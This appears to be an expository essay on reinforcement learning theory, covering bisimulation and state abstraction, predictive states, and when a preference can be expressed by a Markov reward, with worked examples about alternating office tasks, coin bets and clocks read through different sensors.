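Bisimulation is one of several kinds of *state abstraction*, which means any rule for merging states. Li, Walsh and Littman organised the main kinds into a taxonomy in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists its five types. The first preserves the one-step model of rewards and transitions, and Zhang and colleagues identify it with bisimulation. A second type preserves the values of actions under given policies. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions for the other three:

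| Type | Two states may share a group if |
|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | each action has the same value in both, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards |
| $a^*$ | both have the same best action and the same value under optimal behaviour |
| $\pi^*$ | both have the same best action |

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) calls bisimulation the strictest type in the taxonomy. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise cites the taxonomy for the result that bisimulation groups states more finely than merging them by their action values does.

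An example in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how two states can have the same value without being bisimilar. States A and B lead to three other states with different probabilities, but the expected reward from either is 0 at first and 0.5 at every later step. For instance, A could lead to a state that always gives a reward of 0.5, while B leads with equal probability to a state that always gives 1 or one that always gives 0. An agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to distinguish A from B, but bisimulation distinguishes them, as would an agent that wants to be certain of receiving some reward.

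All of these types keep the reward in the definition, and the looser ones depend on it more directly. With the $\pi^*$ type, the state is little more than a label for what the agent should do. This type also may not give a unique grouping. If the agent wants to be on the right between red walls, it should stay in right red and move from left red, but neither action helps it in the blue states. We can group the blue states with either of the red ones, depending on how we break the tie. If the agent wants only red walls, neither action is ever better, so all four states can share a group.

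*Universal Decision Learners* (2026) makes the general point that the grouping of states depends on which facts about rewards and transitions we require it to preserve. If we require it to preserve only the optimal values, it may merge states with different rewards or transitions.

### With no reward there is one state

Dropping the reward from the definition of bisimulation and keeping the transitions doesn't solve the problem, because every environment then has only one state, however complicated it is. Partition refinement starts with all states in one group, since there are no rewards to separate them. Every action leads back to that group with probability 1, so the group never splits.

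A theorem of Chen and Jiang gives another view of this. Take any function $f(s,a)$ that has the same value throughout each group, and update it by the rule that underlies most methods of reinforcement learning:

$$f(s,a) \;\to\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} f(s',a').$$

They prove that a grouping is a bisimulation exactly when updating any function that is constant within groups gives another such function. Updating $f = 0$ gives $r$ itself, so $r$ must at least be constant within groups. If $r$ is zero everywhere and all states are in one group, $f$ depends only on the action and the update turns it into a constant, so the single group is a bisimulation.

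Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) describe this collapse in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, citing an earlier result by Modi and colleagues. They write that bisimulation merges all states into one when the reward is the same everywhere. This concerns them because an agent that has not yet found a reward can't tell one place from another, so its states don't help it explore.

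The problem is common in practice. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) gives the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent may never receive a reward. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves a version of the collapse for representations learned by neural networks. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) tries to prevent the collapse by replacing the actual reward with a learned prediction of it. The random error in the prediction is enough to keep the distances between states from all shrinking to zero. This may help an agent explore, but a definition of the state based on these distances still depends on reward.

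*Towards Control-Centric Representations* describes the merged states as "erroneously considered identical", which is fair if the agent may find a reward later. But the reasoning that merges them is valid, because without rewards or observations, the four states of the building differ only in the names we gave them.

The collapse would also make the check for preferences useless. With only one state, a Markov reward can depend only on the action, so a preference for walking between rooms passes, while Hugo's preference for being on the right fails. Leaving the reward out of the definition without replacing it therefore makes almost every preference history-dependent, whereas including it makes every preference Markov on its own states.

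### Observations in place of the reward

One way out is to require histories in the same group to agree about observations instead of rewards. For every action $a$, observation $o$ and group $G$, two histories in the same group must then satisfy

$$\Pr(o, G \mid h, a) = \Pr(o, G \mid h', a),$$

where each side is the chance of seeing $o$ and landing in $G$.

The observation and the group have to match jointly. Suppose that after $h$ a high note always means the left room comes next and a low note means the right, while after $h'$ the meanings are reversed. If both notes are equally likely, the two histories give the same probabilities for the notes and for the rooms taken separately. But the test "high note, then find yourself on the left" has probability ½ after $h$ and 0 after $h'$. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) requires a joint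 match for the same reason when an agent uses its rewards as observations.

The predictive states are the coarsest grouping that satisfies this condition. In any grouping that satisfies it, each next observation has the same probability after two histories in the same group, and extending both histories by the same possible observation leaves them in a shared group. The probability of a test is a product of these one-step probabilities, so it is the same after both histories. Conversely, each next observation has the same probability after predictively equivalent histories, and they remain equivalent afterwards, so the predictive states satisfy the condition. In the building, this gives four states for Hugo and for everybody else.

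Zhang and colleagues prove a related theorem, that two histories in the same causal state are bisimilar. They count the reward as part of what the agent observes, so histories with different predicted rewards are never in the same causal state. The converse of the theorem is false, although they describe causal states as equivalent to the coarsest bisimulation. In their own kitchen example, the wallpaper affects what the robot will see, so it belongs to the causal state, but the coarsest bisimulation for washing dishes leaves it out. Likewise, the building has four causal states, but the coarsest bisimulation for Hugo's reward has only two groups.

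Allen and colleagues object to methods that predict every detail of what an agent will see, because the resulting states leave nothing out. This is a serious problem for a robot with a camera. It matters less for judging preferences, where the question is which facts belong to the present, and the colour of the walls is one of them. Whoever defines the interface still has to choose which observations the agent can receive. If the agent could not see the colour of the walls, the building would have two predictive states once the agent had seen which room it was in.

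### Agreement about every possible reward

We could instead merge two states only if they are bisimilar for every possible reward, so that no particular preference affects the state. This rule would merge nothing, because for any state there is a possible reward that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and that reward separates it from all the others.

In the building, this rule gives the same four states as the predictive definition, but the two disagree if we start from histories. The fair coin has one predictive state, but a reward could depend on the exact history, for example by paying out only after "bet, tails, pass, heads", so the rule makes every history its own state. This is state augmentation again, and because the state contains the whole past, Tom passes and so does everybody else.

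A shorter list of rewards can merge more states. Two rewards, one for being on the right and one for being between red walls, are enough to separate all four states, since the first fixes the room and the second the colour. If we allow only the first, two states remain. But whoever writes the list then decides which wishes can count as wishes about the present, and would need a reason to include Hugo's and leave out Tom's.

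### Rewards that arrive as signals

Another option is to count a reward as an observation only if the environment emits it as a signal. Suppose a chime sounds whenever the agent is in the right-hand room and the walls are red. Everyone hears the chime at the same times, whether or not they like it, so the state does not depend on their tastes. For an agent that can see, the chime adds nothing to the state. For an agent that can only hear, and has tried both rooms, there are three states: the right-hand room with red walls, the left-hand room with red walls, and either room with blue walls. Bisimulation gives the same three groups for somebody who wants to be in the right-hand room when the walls are red, but here the groups are the same for every listener.

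*Minimal Markovization* explains how a reward that the agent only maximises differs from one it also observes. For example, one machine might always pay one coin, while another pays either nothing or two coins with equal probability. If only the average payout matters, the two machines can be one state. If the agent observes the payout, they must be different states, because their payouts have different probabilities. A payout may also reveal something hidden. An agent that doesn't know which machine it has can tell that it is the second if it receives two coins.

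This rule works when it is clear where a signal comes from. If a casino pays a bonus for betting right after tails, the bonus is a fact about the casino. The test "bet and receive a bonus" has probability 1 after tails and 0 after heads, so the last toss is part of the state for every gambler. Tom's preference for such bets is then Markov.

But suppose Tom carries a gadget that beeps whenever he bets right after tails. If the gadget belongs to the environment, the last toss is part of the state, as it was in the casino. If it belongs to Tom, the beep is one of his own reactions and the coin has one state. The rule doesn't determine which is correct, because the line between an agent and its environment is a convention. Whether Tom's preference is Markov therefore depends on where we draw that line, and we could make any preference Markov by adding a suitable gadget to the environment.

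### Learning states without a reward

An agent can learn its states before it receives any reward. Allen and colleagues, for example, train a neural network both to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations and to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from randomly assembled pairs. A network that treated all observations as the same could do neither task, so the states do not collapse into one.

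They tested this on a six-by-six grid in which an agent moved at random, without rewards, and saw only noisy images of its position. The learned states recovered the layout of the grid. When they added a task with rewards, an agent that used these states learned as well as one that received its true position.

Their definition of a Markov abstraction is stricter than the usual one, which a single group satisfies trivially when there is no reward to predict. They require that the agent can infer as much about the underlying state from the current group as from the whole sequence of earlier groups and actions. If the agent starts on the left, a single group fails this test, because the agent's earlier moves show which room it is in.

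Grouping by room alone satisfies the definition, however, if the walls are equally likely to be red or blue. The agent's past rooms and actions don't help predict the colour, so the probability of red stays at ½. Their training method should still keep the colour if the data include buildings of both colours, because a red room followed by a blue one must be a randomly assembled pair.

Efroni and colleagues drop such facts on purpose. Their example is an agent that walks past a pond and sees ducks, ripples and changes in the light, none of which its actions affect. They split the environment into a part the agent can influence and a part it cannot, and learn only the first. Their algorithm tries sequences of actions and trains a classifier to guess, from the final observation, which sequence the agent followed. If the classifier cannot tell two sequences apart, the algorithm concludes that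 they lead to the same state and discards one.

An agent that starts in the left room can follow four sequences of two actions. "Stay, move" and "move, stay" both end in the right room, and the other two end in the left. Given an observation of the right room, the classifier cannot distinguish between the first two sequences. The colour doesn't help, because the agent's actions never change it. The algorithm therefore finds two states, left and right, without using any reward.

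On these states Hugo's preference is Markov. But suppose someone wants to be on the right when the walls are red and on the left when they are blue. On the right, she would stay if the walls were red and move if they were blue, so her ranking reverses within one state. She therefore counts as history-dependent, although she cares only about her current room and its colour. Efroni and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that whatever the agent cannot influence has no bearing on its task. That is reasonable for ducks, but it restricts what the agent may want.

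## A worker who wants to alternate tasks: memory that only the preference needs

Mina works in an office with two desks, one by the window and one by the door. Her manager moves her to the other desk every day, whatever she does. Each day she either does the filing or answers the phones, and the next morning she sees where she is sitting. Only her current desk affects what she will see, so the environment has two predictive states, one for each desk.

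Mina wants to do different tasks at the two desks and doesn't mind which task goes with which desk. Four policies choose a task from the desk alone. She prefers either of the two that assign different tasks to the desks to either of the two that assign the same task to both. Her state includes everything that affects what she will see, but no Markov reward on it can produce this ranking.

### Four policies and two weights

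Mina's next desk is always the other one, so a Markov reward can depend only on today's desk and task. Let $w_F$ and $w_P$ be the rewards for filing and for answering the phones at the window, and $d_F$ and $d_P$ the rewards at the door. If she starts at the window and the discount is $\gamma$, the total weights of her window days and her door days are

$$W = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad D = \gamma W.$$

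Her choices don't affect these weights, because the manager moves her whatever she does. In the last column of the table, $\gamma = 0.9$, so $W \approx 5.26$ and $D \approx 4.74$. The reward in that column is 1 for filing at the window, 1 for phones at the door, and 0 otherwise.

| At the window | At the door | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| filing | phones | $W w_F + D d_P$ | 10 |
| phones | filing | $W w_P + D d_F$ | 0 |
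| filing | filing | $W w_F + D d_F$ | 5.26 |
| phones | phones | $W w_P + D d_P$ | 4.74 |

The first two rows contain the same four terms as the last two, so the mixed policies have the same total value as the uniform ones. If each mixed policy were worth more than each uniform one, the mixed total would be larger. So no reward expresses Mina's ranking, whatever the discount.

The reward in the example makes one mixed policy the best, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that we can do this for any single policy of this kind by rewarding the agent for following it. But the other mixed policy, which Mina likes just as much, is now the worst of the four. And if she files at the door by mistake, the reward favours filing again at the window the next day, when she would rather answer the phones.

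### When the tasks decide the desk

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward, using an example with two states and two actions that has the same structure as Mina's. They write a policy's value as the sum, over states and actions, of each reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. A suitable reward then exists exactly when a set of linear inequalities has a solution, and their algorithm checks this efficiently for any finite environment.

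They also report that their example fails for every discount and every rule for moving between the states. If Mina's tasks affect where she sits, the weights differ between policies and the sum above no longer works, so we need another argument. Suppose both mixed policies beat both uniform ones. If one of the mixed policies is not optimal, we can change its task at one of the desks without lowering its value (this is the *policy improvement theorem*). But that change makes the policy uniform, and the uniform policies are worth less. So both mixed policies must be optimal. Both tasks are then optimal at each desk, so the uniform policies are optimal too, which contradicts our assumption.

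*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A Markov reward determines a list of optimal actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from these lists. If both of Mina's favourite policies are optimal, both tasks must be on both lists, so doing the same task every time is also optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express a wish to keep walking in the same direction for ever, with no preference about which direction.

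A reward may be able to express a less demanding preference. Suppose a worker objects only to answering the phones at both desks. With a reward of 1 for each day of filing, that policy is worth 0 and the other three are worth 10, 5.26 and 4.74. But if she also wants those three to be equally good, then by the sum from the table, the fourth must have the same value.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Since the sets were random, we can't conclude much about how often people's wishes are like Mina's.

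*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as holding in every finite environment. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state we can express any set of acceptable actions by giving each of them a reward of 1.

### What a Markov reward requires

The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that a Markov reward can express a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

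Four of them come from expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two gambles over histories, its preferences don't go in circles, mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse their order, and a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse it either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the first rules out goals with parts that we cannot compare, and that the third rules out some attitudes to risk. The check for Markov preferences assumes all four, since it starts from a utility on histories and weights it by probability.

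The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is about time. Let $t$ be one step, meaning an action and the observation that follows, and let $A$ and $B$ be two gambles over histories. Write $t \cdot A$ for taking the step $t$ and then facing $A$. For some discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

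With a Markov reward, $t \cdot A$ has value $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, where $u(A)$ is the value of $A$. Both mixtures then have the value $\left(r(t) + \gamma(t)u(A) + \gamma(t)u(B)\right)/(1+\gamma(t))$, so the axiom holds.

To test Mina against the axiom, let her utility on histories be one point for every day on which her task differs from the previous day's. The mixed policies then earn her a point every day after the first, and the uniform ones earn her none. Take $t$ to be a day of filing, $A$ another day of filing and $B$ a day on the phones. The left-hand mixture gives her either two days of filing or one day on the phones. It is worth 0 because neither contains a change. The right-hand mixture gives her a day of filing followed by a day on the phones with probability $1/(1+\gamma(t))$, and otherwise one day of filing. It is worth at least ½ whatever the discount, so Mina violates the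 axiom.

Her preferences also fail the check for Markov preferences. Suppose she is at the window with one day left. If she filed yesterday, answering the phones is worth a point more than filing, and if she answered the phones yesterday, filing is worth a point more. Both histories lead to the same predictive state, but her ranking of the two tasks reverses. Preferences given by a Markov reward always pass the check, so no Markov reward can represent hers.

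But passing the check does not guarantee that a Markov reward exists. Greta can bet on each toss of a fair coin, which has only one predictive state. If she bets, her savings double on heads and halve on tails. If she doesn't bet, they stay the same. Her utility is her final savings. Past tosses multiply the value of every plan by the same positive number, so she ranks plans the same way after every history, and her preference is Markov.

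Now compare two plans for Greta's next two tosses, starting with savings of 1. Both bet on the first toss, but one bets again only after heads and the other only after tails. A bet multiplies her savings by 1.25 on average, so the plans are worth

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 1.25 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1.25 \approx 1.31.$$

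Greta prefers the first plan because she has more to gain when her savings have just doubled. With a Markov reward, let $b$ be the average reward for betting and $p$ the average reward for passing. Both plans are worth $b + \gamma\left(\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 p\right)$, so a Markov reward cannot represent her preference.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a Markov preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility may need a *multiplier* as well as a reward, so that a plan is worth the current reward plus the multiplier times the value of what follows. A reward alone is enough only if the preference also satisfies an additivity axiom. Greta's reward is always 0, and her multiplier is 2 after a winning bet, ½ after a losing one and 1 after a pass. The multiplier depends only on the current step, so she needs no memory of earlier steps. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*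 also lets the discount vary from step to step but keeps it at 1 or below, so its theorem doesn't cover her preference.

Letting the discount depend on Mina's desk and task would not help her. The improvement argument would still work, because it needs only that a better future makes a plan better.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another preference that depends only on the present but that no ordinary reward can represent. Someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. If we also assign plausible utilities to a few routes with jumps, no reward with a fixed discount fits all the utilities.

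### Merging histories that a preference treats alike

Mina fails the check because her desk does not determine what she did yesterday. We could add her whole history to the state, but she doesn't need most of it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find what a preference needs from the history.

One of Haskell's examples is a consumer with a habit. Her enjoyment depends on how far her consumption $c$ exceeds a habit level $z$, which then moves towards what she has just consumed:

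$$z \;\to\; \alpha z + (1-\alpha)c.$$

With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and a starting habit of 2, consuming 4 and then 8 moves the habit to 3 and then 5.5, while consuming 8 and then 6 moves it to 5 and then 5.5. If she cares only about future enjoyment, it makes no difference to her which history occurred, so the habit level can replace the record of what she consumed.

Haskell derives such summaries from the preference itself. The starting point is a *physical state*, which is already Markov for the environment. Two histories are equivalent if

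1. they have the same physical state,
2. every plan for the future is worth the same after both, and
3. they stay equivalent whenever the same consumption and the same next physical state follow both.

At the end, when no plans remain, two histories are equivalent if they have the same final utility. Haskell calls the resulting groups of equivalent histories *preference-augmented states*.

We need the third condition because differences in value between histories can cancel out on average. Suppose Mina silently guesses how a fair coin will land tomorrow and scores a point if she is right. She guesses heads in one history and tails in the other, and the two are otherwise the same. Today every plan has the same expected value after both histories, but once the coin has landed, one history is worth a point more. The two histories must therefore be in different groups from the start.

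Haskell proves that these states are enough to evaluate plans step by step. The value of a plan depends only on the current state, today's consumption and the values the plan could have in the next period. The states are also the coarsest that allow this, meaning that any other set of states that supports the same calculation for the same utility separates every pair of histories that these separate. Causal states have the corresponding property for prediction. However, Haskell doesn't simplify the physical state, so if the environment's description includes the weather, a consumer's state does too, even if she is indifferent to it.

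The theorem covers a fixed number of periods. In each period, the agent decides how much to consume, and the physical state changes by itself. Higher consumption has to be better when the future is equally good. Haskell also fixes one utility scale throughout, including for comparisons between different histories. Mina's desks do change by themselves, but her choice between filing and answering the phones is not a choice between larger and smaller amounts, so we can still apply the merging rule to her, but only informally.

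After ten days of filing or answering the phones, she has one of 1,024 possible histories, all of which leave her at the same desk. Her score so far is between 0 and 9. Haskell's rule separates any two histories with different scores, because at least one plan has a different value after each. Suppose one history has a score of 3 and ends with filing, and another has a score of 2 and ends with the phones. Filing once more gives a total of 3 in both cases, but answering the phones gives 4 and 2. The rule also separates histories with different last tasks, which makes 20 groups.

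If we only want to know which plan Mina prefers, we need to remember only the last task, because the score so far adds the same amount to every plan. *Rethinking the Discount Factor* uses a rule of this kind, merging histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences between policies.

| Histories share a group if they have | Groups after ten days |
|---|---|
| the same task on every day | 1,024 |
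| the same value for every plan | 20 |
| the same ranking of plans | 2 |
| the same predictions | 1 |

The gap between 20 and 2 depends on what we count as the value of a plan. If we count only future points, as with the consumer's habit, Haskell's rule also gives two groups. We need the running total to compare how well Mina's life has gone in two histories, but not to advise her what to do next.

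### Two memories to compare

*Preference memory* is what a person must remember to apply a preference, beyond what she needs to predict the environment. Mina needs to know her desk to predict where she will sit, and she must remember her last task to decide what to do today. Her preference memory is therefore one bit. If we add that bit to the state, a reward of 1 for changing tasks is a Markov reward and expresses her preference exactly.

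In any environment, we can find the preference memory by grouping the histories within each predictive state by how the preference ranks plans after them, then counting the groups. If every state has only one group, the preference needs no extra memory and is Markov. This is the same check as before, except that it compares the memory needed for prediction with the memory needed for the preference.

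The count has to include histories that the agent would normally avoid. If Mina always files at the window and answers the phones at the door, she can tell from her desk what she did yesterday, so she can manage without the extra bit. She needs it again if she slips and does a task at the wrong desk.

Every preference is Markov on its own preference-augmented states, just as every reward is Markov on the states that bisimulation builds from it. So we learn something about Mina's preference only by comparing its augmented states with states defined without reference to what she wants.

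The comparison also explains why the label on Ines's preference changed when somebody replaced the even process with a fair coin. She has to remember the parity of the run with either source, but predicting the coin doesn't require it, so her preference memory goes from zero to one bit.

History-dependent preferences also differ in how much memory they need. Tom and Mina need one bit each, but someone who cared about the exact order of all her past tasks would need her whole history. Abel and colleagues leave out history-dependent rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with time. Mina's reward depends on history too, but once she has started work it needs only four states, one for each combination of desk and last task.

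Greta's preference memory is zero, even though she has no Markov reward. This is consistent because preference memory measures only what an agent must remember, while the reward theorems also restrict how the agent may combine the present with the future.

If we are unsure what the environment's state is, we are equally unsure about the preference memory. Suppose people who phone the office tend to ring back the next day, and Mina observes each evening whether her day was busy. The test "answer the phones and have a busy day" then has a higher probability after a day on the phones than after a day of filing. Her last task is therefore part of the predictive state, so her preference memory is zero and her preference is Markov.

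However well we understand what Mina wants, we can't say whether her preference is Markov if we don't know whether people ring back, or can't agree whether a busy day counts as one of her observations.

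## A four-phase clock read through different sensors

Whether Mina's preference is Markov can depend on what she observes about her day. A four-phase clock shows this kind of dependence more simply. It starts at phase 0 and advances one phase per tick, returning to 0 after phase 3. Petra and Zoe each have such a clock. After each tick, Petra's sensor reports whether the phase is odd, and Zoe's reports whether it is 0. At each step, they can wait for the next tick or stop the clock for good, after which the sensor stays blank.

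Both know that their clock started at 0. If they keep waiting, they will get these readings:

| Ticks so far | Petra's next four readings (is it odd?) | Zoe's next four readings (is it 0?) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes, no, yes, no | no, no, no, yes |
| 1 | no, yes, no, yes | no, no, yes, no |
| 2 | yes, no, yes, no | no, yes, no, no |
| 3 | no, yes, no, yes | yes, no, no, no |

After four ticks the clock is back at 0 and the rows repeat. Petra's rows for 0 and 2 ticks are the same, and so are her rows for 1 and 3, so her clock has two predictive states, "even" and "odd". Zoe's four rows all differ, so her clock has four. (Each clock also has a "stopped" state, in which there is nothing left to decide.)

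Zoe's and Petra's sensors each give one yes or no per tick. Petra's groups the phases into {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and Zoe's groups them into {0} and {1, 2, 3}, so neither grouping is finer than the other. Zoe has more states because her "yes" comes only once every four ticks, and predicting when it will come requires knowing the exact phase.

Renaming a sensor's readings doesn't change the states. If Petra's sensor showed a green light for odd and a red light for even, she would still have two states. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) points out that causal states stay the same under any one-to-one change in the readings, and for that reason calls the ε-machine an intrinsic property of the process. This doesn't apply to switching from Petra's sensor to Zoe's, because Zoe's "no" covers both odd and even phases, so her readings aren't a renaming of Petra's.

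The number of states also depends on how often an observer looks. If Zoe looked only at every second tick, she would see phases 0 and 2 in turn and have two states. If she looked only at every fourth tick, she would always see the same phase and have one state.

### Stopping after a multiple of four ticks

Suppose Petra and Zoe both want to stop the clock after a multiple of four ticks. Stopping then is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Both can count ticks, so both always know whether this is the moment. Compare what they would prefer after two ticks and after four:

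| Ticks so far | Stop now | Wait two ticks, then stop | Petra's state | Zoe's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | even | phase 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | even | phase 0 |

Both histories lead to the same state for Petra, but her ranking reverses, so her preference is history-dependent. Zoe's preference is Markov because any two histories that lead to the same state for her differ by a multiple of four ticks, and every plan therefore has the same value after both.

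Petra has a preference memory of one bit, because within each of her states she must also remember which of two phases the clock is in. Zoe keeps the same count as Petra, but her preference memory is zero because she already needs that count to predict her readings.

Ines's preference also changed its label while she wanted the same thing, but in her case somebody had replaced the source. Petra and Zoe have identical clocks. Anyone who knows the starting phase and counts the ticks can predict every reading, so the sensors give the two women no information, and both could stop at the right moment without them. The third requirement, that the state must not depend on the observer's sensors, still fails here.

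Petra's label can also change because of a reading she never takes. Suppose her clock has a button, which she never presses, that would make it chime if the phase is 0. The test "press the button and hear a chime" has probability 1 after four ticks and 0 after two, so she now has four states and her preference is Markov.

### A better sensor with fewer states

An observer who sees less can have more states, although the clock might suggest the opposite. For example, when the switch that an agent can hold or reset is read through a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, it has infinitely many states, one for each net count of 1s over 0s.

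Now suppose the sensor never makes a mistake, so after any reading the agent knows where the switch is. If it holds, the next reading will be the same as the last one. If it resets, the next reading will be 1 with probability ½. Everything before the last reading is irrelevant, so once the agent has taken a reading there are only two states.

The error-free sensor is better, because its owner could imitate the noisy sensor by changing each reading with probability 0.1, but the owner of the noisy sensor can't recover the error-free readings. Yet the number of states rises and then falls as the sensor gets worse. The last column assumes that the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between holding and resetting.

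| Chance that a reading is wrong | Number of states | Average bits needed to record the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | infinitely many | about 2.9 |
| ½ | 1 | 0 |

Any error rate strictly between 0 and ½ gives infinitely many states, because when a reading may be wrong, earlier readings still provide useful evidence about the switch. If a reading is error-free, the agent doesn't need earlier evidence, and at an error rate of ½ the readings provide no evidence.

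Suppose the agent can also stop, and wants to stop when it has read exactly three more 1s than 0s since the last reset. With the error-free sensor, this means stopping after three 1s, because all the readings after a reset are the same.

| Readings since the reset | Plan | Value with the error-free sensor | Value with the noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop now | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | hold twice, then stop | 1 | 0.73 |
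| 1, 1, 1 | stop now | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | hold twice, then stop | 0 | 0.18 |

With either sensor, the agent prefers to hold after a single 1 and to stop after three 1s. With the noisy sensor, the state is the net count, so these histories lead to different states and the preference is Markov. With the error-free sensor, both histories lead to the state "the switch is at 1", so the preference is history-dependent. Switching to a better sensor would therefore make this preference history-dependent, whereas Petra could make her preference Markov by switching to Zoe's sensor.

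### Knowing the coin and guessing at it

Two observers with the same sensors can also have different states because they know different things. A coin known to be fair has one predictive state, whatever has come up before. But suppose an observer doesn't know the coin's bias $p$, meaning its chance of landing heads, and starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. (This is a *uniform prior*.) For a given $p$, a particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails has probability $p^h(1-p)^t$. Averaging over $p$ gives her probability that the next flip is heads:

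$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{h+1}(1-p)^t\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^t\,dp} = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

After 3 heads in 4 flips this is $\tfrac{4}{6} = \tfrac23$. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the two counts are all she needs for prediction.

She needs both counts. After a single flip that lands heads, the formula gives ⅔ for the next flip, the same as after 3 heads in 4 flips. But the chance that the next two flips are both heads is $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac12$ in the first case and $\tfrac46 \cdot \tfrac57 \approx 0.476$ in the second. The two histories therefore lead to different states, as do any two histories with different counts.

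An observer might also know that the bias is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. Her flips then have the same probabilities as the noisy sensor's readings while the agent holds the switch, so her state is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The table compares two wishes about the same coin under each kind of knowledge.

| What the observer knows | What fixes the state | Chance of heads after 3 heads in 4 flips | Stop when heads lead by three | Stop after ten flips |
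|---|---|---|---|---|
| the coin is fair | nothing | ½ | history-dependent | history-dependent |
| the bias is 0.9 or 0.1 | heads minus tails | 0.890 | Markov | history-dependent |
| the bias could be anything | both counts | ⅔ | Markov | Markov |

The less the observer knows at the start, the more of the past the state includes, and the more preferences count as Markov. Some preferences remain history-dependent in every row. For example, Tom likes to bet after tails, so he ranks his plans differently after heads then tails than after tails then heads, even though both histories have the same counts of heads and tails.

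Prior knowledge matters for the clock too. Suppose Zoe doesn't know where her clock started and thinks all four phases equally likely. This adds three states, which she can be in before her first "yes". They correspond to having seen "no" zero, one or two times, and the chance that the next reading is "yes" is ¼, ⅓ or ½ respectively. The readings "no, no, yes" and "no, no, no, yes" both tell her that the clock is now at 0, so they lead to the same state. But she has counted three ticks after the first sequence and four after the second, and she wants to stop only after four. Her preference is therefore no longer Markov, as it was when she knew where the clock started.

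### Whose probabilities?

The environment function $e(o \mid h, a)$ returns a probability for each observation, but the definition doesn't specify which kind of probability. For a coin flip, it could be the *chance* of heads, which is a property of the coin, or an observer's *credence*, which is how strongly she expects heads. If it is a chance, every coin with a fixed bias has one state, even if nobody knows the bias. If it is a credence, a fair coin has one state for an observer who knows that it is fair and infinitely many for an observer with a uniform prior over its bias.

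The table of histories against tests can't show whether the counts are physically present in the system, because a very different system has the same table. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and at each step someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After $h$ red and $t$ blue draws, the urn holds $h+1$ red balls among $h+t+2$ in all, so the next draw is red with probability $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. The observer with the uniform prior assigns the same probability to heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. Anyone could open the urn and see the two counts, but the coin contains no trace of them, and they are part of the state only because the observer is learning.

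We can check for Markov preferences under either reading if we use the same probabilities throughout. Suppose a gambler wants only money and has a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads. A bet wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before any flips, the bet is worth 0.5 to her. After four tails, her probability of heads is ⅙ and the bet is worth −0.5, so she would rather pass. If we took the states from the chances and the values from her credences, her preference between betting and passing would reverse within the coin's only state. She would count as history-dependent because her expectations had changed, as Dana did under the fixed controller.

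Her preference is Markov whether we use her credences for both or chances for both. But using credences makes the state depend on what she knew at the start, while using chances means judging a ranking she couldn't follow, since she doesn't know the coin's bias.

In one example from *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014), nature sets the probabilities of moving from one condition to another, and a scientist sets the probabilities of the starting conditions, if only implicitly. The scientist also chooses what to predict, such as where a flock's centre of mass will be rather than where each bird will be. A coin's unknown bias is a starting condition that never changes, so on this account the scientist sets its probabilities and is therefore responsible for the counts in the coin's state.

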